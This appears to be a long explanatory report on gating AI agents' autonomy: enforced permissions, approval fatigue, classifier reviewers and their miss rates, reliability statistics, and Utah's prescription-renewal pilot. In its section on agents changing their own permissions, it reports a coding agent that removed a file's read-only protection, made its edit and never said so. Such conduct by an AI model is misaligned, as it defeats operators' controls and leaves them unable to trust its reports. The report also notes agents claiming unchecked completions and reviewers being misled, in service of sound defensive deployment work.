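If a shop uses an AI agent to issue refunds, its payment system can enforce a $50 limit and reject a $5,000 refund whatever the model outputs. Writing "never refund more than $50" in the agent's prompt wouldn't enforce the limit, because a prompt injection could lead the model to ignore it.

Many developers rely on written rules alone. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found 870 security rules. Only about 4–16% of the rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be, and Yan did not check whether developers had switched those controls on. The search missed about a third of eligible rules, so the share could differ for the rest. A developer can replace "Never run npm publish", which forbids releasing a software package, with a setting that blocks the command.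 But no simple setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because enforcing it requires judging what counts as a secret. Such rules are still worth writing because they may make failures rarer, but an operator should ignore them when estimating the blast radius.

Enforcement starts with giving the agent its own account, so that the organization can limit the agent, trace its actions and shut it off without affecting any employee. IMDA recommends linking each account to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and keeping all accounts in a central register. It also recommends that nobody give an agent more access than they have themselves, but even equal access is often too much. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), as saying he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles".

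Credentials should be narrow and expire quickly. If the refund agent's token works only for refunds and expires after 15 minutes, someone who steals it can do little with it and has little time to do it. The PocketOS token, by contrast, gave far more access than its purpose required.

Software outside the model then checks every call. When the agent requests a $40 refund, the software confirms that the token is valid, that the order belongs to an open request, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the amount is within the individual and daily limits. If the software can't reach the records it needs, it should refuse the call. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in IMDA's guide, applies this approach to its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent can use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum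 total it can transfer. A protected part of the hardware checks each action against the credential. It also holds the salaries and bank details, so the agent sees only reference codes and can't leak the underlying data.

A check like this works well for a refund tool, which takes an order number and an amount, but less well for a tool that runs any command. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", a routine instruction to delete old build files and compile a program again. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, with a different clean-up script, it deletes the source code and its history. A rule based only on the command can't distinguish the two cases. A sandbox helps because it limits what any command can reach, including commands that nobody thought to forbid.

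The agent must also be unable to change its own permissions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a coding agent that tried to edit a file and found it was read-only. The project's instructions included a policy on protected files. The agent's account had the power to remove the protection, and the agent did so, made its edit and never mentioned it. In another run, an agent tried several ways around a protected file and stopped only when the computer asked for an administrator's password, which the agent didn't have.

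An operator can easily test these restrictions by attempting forbidden actions before deployment, as IMDA suggests. For the shop, that would mean submitting a $51 refund and a second refund on the same order. But even with perfect enforcement, someone or something still has to judge whether a customer deserves the $40 refund.

### How human approval wears out

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when they see the whole job than when they see one command.

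Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with the agent. At one point in each session, Anthropic replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, though, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

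Some users also turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, about half of the users of its command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which means they allow almost anything. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found the same habit at OpenAI. For example, one user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

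Familiarity is part of the reason, since experienced users skip manual approval more often than new ones. Sometimes the agent's performance justifies this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But supervision can also be lower on harder work. Among Anthropic's business customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones, probably because complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one.

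Operators can slow the decline by asking for approval less often and more clearly. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for the project. CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, and can ask again if a previously approved command has something suspicious added to it.

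### Automatic approval

Anthropic and OpenAI have both handed most of these decisions to a second AI model. In Anthropic's version, called auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Riskier actions, such as running commands, go to a classifier, which allows or blocks them. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at length only if that decision is to block. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the content the agent has read, which might contain a prompt injection. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

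Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in it, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although automated scripts and the configuration for US health data still started with manual approval.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, covers only actions that would leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it opens no new folders or network connections. In the terms used here, the agent gains autonomy but its permissions stay the same. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to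 ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have received all 720 requests.

The companies' own tests show how often the reviewers make mistakes:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code, 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
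| Claude Code, the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Codex, synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex, synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |

The 17% figure comes from the most realistic dangerous cases, but there are so few that the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking the agent to "clean up" proposed changes does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

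Even a fairly low miss rate matters at scale. Suppose an organisation's agents send 100,000 actions a month for review and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A reviewer that misses 10% of the dangerous actions lets ten through each month. If it also blocks 0.4% of the harmless ones, only 90 of its roughly 490 blocks are justified, and anyone who reads them will mostly see false alarms.

The classifier did far better than people in the tester experiment. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that it allowed. Human review of this kind would have added little to the classifier, since requiring both to approve would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

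Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and may have used different modes for different work. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so most of the resistance comes from the models rather than from auto mode.

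An independent test by Wu and colleagues had less favorable results. They gave agents 682 ordinary coding requests that could easily lead to harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. In another 102 tasks, the harmful code was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, and harm occurred in 71.6% with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode. They ran auto mode with an agent and a classifier from other companies, and the runs without approval used a different harness, so these numbers don't measure Anthropic's product as customers use it. But a reviewer that can't see what a command will do can miss the harm whichever model it runs on.

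Caper runs each command in a sandbox first, shows the reviewer what changed, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier and the models stayed the same, harm on the hidden-code tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it works much better for file changes than for issuing refunds.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, since their red teams found ways to mislead it. They also say it should not count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

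### Whether a person can stay involved at every step

At a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026, US officials disagreed about human oversight of AI agents. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop, according to MeriTalk. Rojas, of the USDA, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

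Rojas's argument was about staffing, but the tester experiment suggests that a fully staffed agency would have the same problem. Someone who clicks through hundreds of requests is involved at every step and still misses most of the dangerous ones. Phogat's position holds up better if being in the loop means setting the agent's goals, deciding the few actions that matter most, and being able to stop it. Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said at the same event that the employees responsible for an agent need a kill switch.

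IMDA recommends reserving human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and asking approvers to justify the riskiest decisions in writing. It also recommends auditing the approvers by tracking how often they overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. A low overrule rate could mean either that the approver has stopped reading or that the agent's decisions are good. The shop could find out which by occasionally planting a bogus refund among the real ones and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

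## How much evidence a wider stage needs

Suppose the online shop's refund agent has handled 300 requests without a mistake. An agent that gets one request in ten wrong would almost never do that, but one that gets one in 200 wrong would have a 22% chance. Before giving the agent more permissions, the shop needs to know which failure rates this record rules out.

### What a clean record rules out

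If an agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per 100,000 tasks at that rate | Time the shop needs, at 1,000 requests a week |
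|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 3 weeks |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 7 months |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 57 years |

An agent with a clean record may fail much less often than its upper limit. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, apply the formula to the common rule of trusting an agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh action fails is only about 8.3%. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software for controlling agents, calculate that an operator needs 59 clean runs to exclude a failure rate above 5% and 598 to exclude one above 0.5%.

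Even a 0.5% failure rate per action may be too high for an agent that works unattended. At that rate, 1,000 actions produce five failures on average and have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one.

A strict gate also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average has one-tenth the failure rate that a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tasks.

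### When the agent has failed

Each failure makes the trial longer. To keep the upper limit at 1 in 1,000, the shop needs about 4,700 tasks in total if one fails, 6,300 if two fail and 10,500 if five fail. These figures assume that the agent stays the same throughout.

After an agent fails, somebody usually tries to fix it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be running the software for a long time without seeing a new fault. They also found that fixes bring diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, between the 40th failure and the 130th, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364. Frequent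 faults show up first, so an agent that improves quickly in its first month will probably improve more slowly in its second.

Taneja and Weber's scheme restarts the count at zero whenever a person rejects an action. An agent that fails 5% of the time then needs an average of 392 reviewed actions to get 59 approvals in a row. With unlimited attempts, even a bad agent eventually succeeds. One that fails 10% of the time, twice the tolerated rate, would be promoted after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. An operator that restarts the count should therefore limit the number of attempts.

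### Checking the results more than once

The same problem affects an operator that keeps checking the results and promotes the agent as soon as they look good enough. Suppose the target is an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the failure rate. The agent could meet it after 299 tasks with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but about a 12% chance of passing at one of the five. If the operator kept checking indefinitely, the agent would eventually pass.

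The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tasks in advance. An operator that wants to check constantly can use a test that allows for it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) describes one such test. The operator picks the failure rate *p*₀ it expects from a good agent and a higher rate *q* it wants to exclude, then keeps a running score. Each success adds ln((1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *q*)), each failure subtracts ln(*q*/*p*₀), and the agent passes if the score reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.

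With *p*₀ at 1 in 1,000 and *q* at 1 in 100, a success adds about 0.009 and a failure subtracts 2.3. The agent needs 332 clean tasks instead of 299, and each failure adds about 255 tasks to that requirement. In return, an agent that always has at least a 1 in 100 chance of failing each task has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however often the operator checks the results.

### How severity changes the number

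The shop can work out how many tasks it needs from the loss it is willing to accept. If it expects *N* refunds a month and each failure costs at most *H* dollars, a clean record of *n* tasks limits the expected monthly loss to about 3*NH*/*n*. Keeping that loss within a budget of *B* dollars takes *n* = 3*NH*/*B* clean tasks. With 4,000 refunds a month, a $50 limit and a $500 budget, the shop needs 1,200 clean tasks. With a $200 limit, it needs 4,800, because the number of tasks is proportional to the most a failure can cost.

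This works for losses that the shop can absorb and add up. The shop would learn little from averaging a leak of its customer database with a thousand wrong $5 refunds, so a gate should have a separate, stricter limit for serious failures.

Taneja and Weber's scheme always requires a person's approval for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including deleting data, reading credentials and releasing software, because these actions can't be undone, however clean the agent's record. This is a sensible default for a coding agent, but too strict as a general rule because people make irreversible mistakes too. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

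### Tasks that fail together

The 3/*n* limit assumes that tasks are independent. Suppose the shop's 3,000 refunds came in groups of ten near-identical requests, each group about a single faulty product, and the agent got either all ten right or all ten wrong. The shop would then have only 300 independent results, and its upper limit would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation between tests by treating the chance of a failure right after another as a separate unknown. An operator without a statistician can count each group of similar tasks once instead of counting every task, which is cruder but prevents the worst overconfidence.

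### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record may only mean that nobody saw the failures. If reviewers notice a fraction *d* of them, the upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(*dn*). In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. If the shop's staff were equally bad at spotting wrong refunds, 300 approvals without a rejection would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 7%.

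Taneja and Weber raise the related worry that approvals measure the agent and its reviewer together, and promotion then removes the reviewer. Their rule partly addresses this by counting rejections against the agent. Failures that reviewers approve are the bigger problem because they count as successes.

The agent's own reports are a poor substitute for checked results. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 sessions in which one developer at Intel worked with a coding agent. Of the to-do items the agent marked complete after editing files, 57.8% had no check of any kind between the edit and the mark. Many of those edits may have been fine, but an operator couldn't count them as successes.

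### Attackers choose their moment

If nobody tried to hijack the agent during 3,000 refunds, its clean record is no evidence of how it would respond to an attack. An attacker who finds a weakness can also exploit it repeatedly, so the failure rate may rise suddenly.

Singh proves that no finite test can exclude an attacker who leaves the agent alone until it has passed. A stricter test doesn't solve this, because the possible harm grows with the number of tasks that nobody monitors afterwards. Continued monitoring helps if the operator can withdraw permissions. In Singh's trials, it reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its current score. The agent also did fewer tasks, because the monitor sometimes stopped it. Testing would have the same limitation without an attacker if the agent behaved differently when tested.

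### New tasks, models and tools

A wider stage usually brings new kinds of task. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knows how to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. When the shop raises its limit from $50 to $200, the agent will handle refunds for more expensive goods and probably face more determined fraud. The shop can't predict from the agent's record on small refunds how it will handle these. It can have the agent recommend decisions on larger refunds while staff still make the decisions, and count those results separately. If one request in ten is for a larger refund, collecting 300 of them takes three weeks.

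A new model or tool can weaken the record even if the tasks stay the same. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between whether evidence is valid and whether it is applicable. A test of version 17 of an agent's harness is still valid after the operator installs version 18, but it may no longer apply to the agent in use.

Restarting the trial after every model update would be safe but wasteful, and if the provider releases updates monthly, a long trial might never finish. The shop could instead keep using a fixed version during the trial, or run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a rule for such comparisons. An update must improve at least one main measure by a set margin, and must not worsen any protected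 measure by more than a set tolerance. Both conditions use the lower end of the confidence range, so an update that looks much better on a small sample can still fail.

### What operating experience can show

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and nuclear plants long before AI agents. The usual requirement for critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees a system run for *t* hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running another *t* hours without failing. To give it a 50:50 chance of running a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing, which is more than 100,000 years.

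Their formula also helps set the size of a stage. After *n* clean tasks, the chance that the next *m* are clean too is about *n*/(*n* + *m*). After 300 clean refunds, the shop has about a 50% chance of seeing no failure in the next 300, but only about a 9% chance in the next 3,000. Expanding stages gradually keeps the number of tasks in line with the evidence.

Evidence about agents can accumulate much faster than evidence about aircraft. The single shop needs 57 years to handle 3 million refunds, but a company running the same agent for 1,000 such shops would handle that many in three weeks. Pooling results like this makes very low failure rates testable, provided the shops are alike. Littlewood and Strigini caution that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another.

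*Driving to Safety* (2016), by the research organisation RAND, applied the classical method to self-driving cars. Showing that a car causes no more than one death per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without a death, by the 3/*n* rule. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares RAND's approach with conservative Bayesian inference, which also uses what the assessor believed before the test. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". The method then uses whichever full set of beliefs consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

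Suppose an operator wants to be 95% sure that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and starts out 90% sure that it is at most 1 in 10,000. In the most pessimistic case consistent with that belief, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. Each task completed without a failure makes the lower rate slightly more likely, and about 830 such tasks bring the operator to 95%. An operator who started out only 50% sure would need about 3,270. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that strong prior confidence can reduce the testing needed for self-driving cars to a feasible amount.

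Justifying the 90% is the hard part. Another of Littlewood and Strigini's formulas gives an expected success rate of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n*. To support 90%, a vendor would need eight successful agents in a row, each built in a similar way for a similar job. Few vendors have that history, so most operators should rely mainly on their own trial.

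Researchers have also connected this method to staged deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer puts self-driving cars into use in stages. At each stage, the developer conservatively estimates the chance that the cars will get through a limited future period without failure, and safe operation raises the estimate for later stages. Related methods let the developer carry over some evidence from before a software change if there is good reason to believe the change was an improvement.

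### Other evidence a gate can use

Red-team results should be a separate condition for moving to a wider stage, because the share of attacks that succeed depends on who attacked and for how long. The firmest requirement is that no attack gets past the limits enforced outside the model.

Shadow operation, as in the shop's read-only stage, gives evidence about new tasks at little risk, but it can't test everything. Shajari notes that trading with pretend money can show whether an agent keeps to its limits, but can't fully show how it will cope with partly filled orders or the effect of its own trades on prices. Similarly, shadow refunds don't test how an agent responds to a customer who argues back.

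Near misses are failures that a safeguard stopped, such as an attempted $500 refund that the payment system rejected. They are more common than serious failures, so they can reveal a problem sooner. If the agent attempts an oversized refund in 12 of 3,000 tasks, the shop has lost no money but has learned that it depends heavily on the payment limit. It should find out why the agent attempts these refunds before raising that limit.

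Recovery needs its own test, because a backup that nobody has restored is weak evidence that recovery will work. An operator can test rollback by making a harmless change, reversing it, and timing the reversal. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps (2026)*, which covers agents that run computer networks, recommends stronger gates, rollback triggers and spending limits as autonomy grows, though it describes this as a design rule and not a measurement.

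### Measuring an agent's reliability

An agent's average success rate hides differences that matter to a gate. Two agents may both complete 80% of tasks, but one always fails on the same kind of task while the other fails at random. The shop can send the first agent's weak cases to staff, but it can't do that for the second. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures to capture such differences:

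| Quality | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of time and money |
| Robustness | How much the success rate falls when tools fail, when tools or data change format, and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a combined score for both |
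| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

One measure of outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed when an agent repeats a task several times. With five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. A high score therefore shows only that the agent's results are repeatable, not that the agent is good.

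Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail 20% of the time.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy, rising moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when a user reworded the request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall chance of success, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which answers were wrong. Newer models also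 broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, the failure the refund shop most needs to avoid.

These results come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and another AI model judged the safety violations. The tests included no attacks, and stronger models have come out since. The results are more useful for deciding what an operator should measure than for predicting how its own agent will perform. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into live use, but they don't propose any values. They leave safety out of their overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare disaster, and a deployment gate should also assess safety separately.

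### Two proposals that tie authority to evidence

Shajari's proposal makes an agent's permissions depend on evidence that still applies. A person sets an upper limit on what the agent may ever do. Software records which evidence supports each permission and under what conditions, and narrows the permission when those conditions no longer hold. The agent can't judge its own evidence or raise its own limit. Every change in permissions gets a new version number, so the system can reject actions approved under the old permissions but not yet carried out.

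The prototype controls a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the evidence supported live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions the agent had been tested in, the system cut the maximum to $1,000, removed permission for live trading and required human approval. It restored the earlier permissions when the market returned to normal. Under a more risk-tolerant policy, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000 after the same market change. The prototype hasn't been used for real trading. A gate is meant to let an agent earn wider permissions step by step, but the tests covered only losing permissions and regaining them.

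Khan and K S propose five levels for coding agents and specify the evidence that each requires. At the lowest level, the agent suggests changes and a person applies them. Before an agent can hand back edits without approval at each step, every claim it makes of completed work must be verified or clearly flagged. Before several agents can build on one another's work, the operator must be able to trace every file passed between them, and at least 95% of the agents' completion claims must have independent proof. Before agents can release software unattended, there must be a signed record for every file and automatic demotion if results get worse.

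In Khan and K S's data from real work, only 42.2% of completion claims in the 45 sessions had proof, far below the 95% target. The current prototype records whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so even a failed test counts as proof. The gates are still proposals, because Khan and K S have built the part that records evidence but not the part that would grant or withdraw permissions. Neither scheme has therefore been shown to promote agents safely in real use.

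### A sample gate

The shop's refund agent currently needs approval for each refund, and the shop wants to let it issue refunds of up to $50 alone, with a total limit of $1,000 a day. A reasonable gate might look like this:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Length of trial | The next 3,000 refund requests of up to $50, a number fixed in advance |
| Serious failures, such as paying the wrong person or leaking customer data | None |
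| Minor failures, such as a wrong amount within the limit | At most 20 |
| Coverage | At least 300 requests of each common type; rarer types still need approval |
| Reviewers | Staff catch at least 45 of 50 extra wrong refunds that a manager plants |
| Repeated runs | The agent makes the same decision five times out of five on at least 95 of 100 old requests |
| Red team | In two weeks of attempts, no refund above $50, no second refund on an order and no leak |
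| Recovery | Staff stop the agent within five minutes and cancel 20 test refunds before the money leaves |
| Changes | A new model, tool or prompt restarts the count |
| Decision | The head of finance approves the move in writing and is free to refuse |

If three-quarters of the shop's 1,000 weekly requests are for $50 or less, the trial takes four weeks. If there are no serious failures and reviewers catch 90% of mistakes, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is about 1 in 900. If there are twenty minor failures, the upper limit on their rate is just under 1 in 100, or slightly above it after allowing for the mistakes that reviewers miss. At that rate, the daily cap would keep the expected loss from minor failures to around $70 a week.

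The limit on serious failures is harder to accept. If the agent issues 100 refunds a week on its own, a rate of 1 in 900 would mean a serious failure about every nine weeks. That may be tolerable if the failure is a $50 payment to the wrong person, but probably not if it is a leak of customer data. Testing for a rate ten times lower would take the shop most of a year. The shop would do better to keep as much customer data as possible out of the agent's reach, as Terminal 3 does by giving its payroll agent only reference codes.

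## A staged rollout in medicine: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The plan has three phases, moving from full supervision to occasional checks. Doctronic, the company that runs the agent, signed an agreement with the state in October 2025, and the service was live by early January 2026. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules during the trial, and Doctronic agreed to report its results monthly. The agreement and some of the results are public, so the trial is a good example for studying a staged rollout where a mistake could injure someone.

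### How the agent renews a prescription

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, which the law restricts because people misuse them.

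A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks that the names match and looks up the prescription through Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor. Otherwise the agent asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what side effects the patient has noticed, what else they take, and whether they have had the blood tests the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

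The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamin E to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state has since removed butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The remaining 190 still differ greatly in risk. A mistaken renewal of vitamin E hardly matters, but if the agent misses an interaction with a blood thinner, the patient could bleed to death.

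### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Other accounts differ from these signed terms. In January 2026, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described the first phase as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That is close to the current rule, which the state adopted in place of the original. Each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives the original threshold as 250 prescriptions in total, but the agreement sets it at 250 patients. Because one patient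 can renew several drugs, 250 patients could mean many more than 250 prescriptions.

The change was an improvement because, under the original rule, blood thinners could have entered phase two on the basis of 250 patients taking cholesterol drugs. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every drug reaches phase two. But the classes are still broad. One includes both levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and glipizide, a diabetes drug that can lower blood sugar to dangerous levels. The agent could complete its 250 reviews in that class after renewing glipizide only a few times.

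Accounts of the second phase differ too. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in phase two. The agreement requires doctors to review every decision for all 1,000 patients in that phase, with sampling beginning only in phase three.

The bigger weakness is that the agreement doesn't specify what results would be good enough. Doctronic has to measure several things, including how often doctors agree with the agent and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a doctor. Utah did set thresholds for a later pilot by Legion Health, a mental-health company whose AI also renews prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors have to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

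### The first five months

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care appointments, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases. Both company founders co-wrote the study. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug, so the result was weak evidence of how the agent would handle renewals.

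In May 2026, the state published data from the first five months of actual renewals. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. A doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. At least one of the two approved 97%. Of the cases that the agent escalated, doctors considered 31% overcautious. Put together, these percentages give the following results for every 100 requests:

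| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---:|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 66 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 4 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 2 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 9 |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size, which greatly affects how high the true rejection rate could be. If doctors rejected 3 of 100 recommended renewals, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%, compared with about 4% if they rejected 30 of 1,000.

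The doctors worked for Doctronic, so they had some reason to be generous. The second review also raised the 97% figure, because second doctors saw only renewals that the first had questioned and so could overturn objections but not approvals. They approved about two-thirds of these renewals. Doctronic could make the comparison fairer by mixing in some renewals that the first doctor had approved, without telling the second doctor which were which.

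State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, answers part of this criticism by reporting that doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another. This suggests that 91% may be close to the best score any system could get, but also that agreement is a crude measure of safety. Two doctors may disagree about whether a patient can wait another month for a routine blood test, and both may overlook the same dangerous drug interaction.

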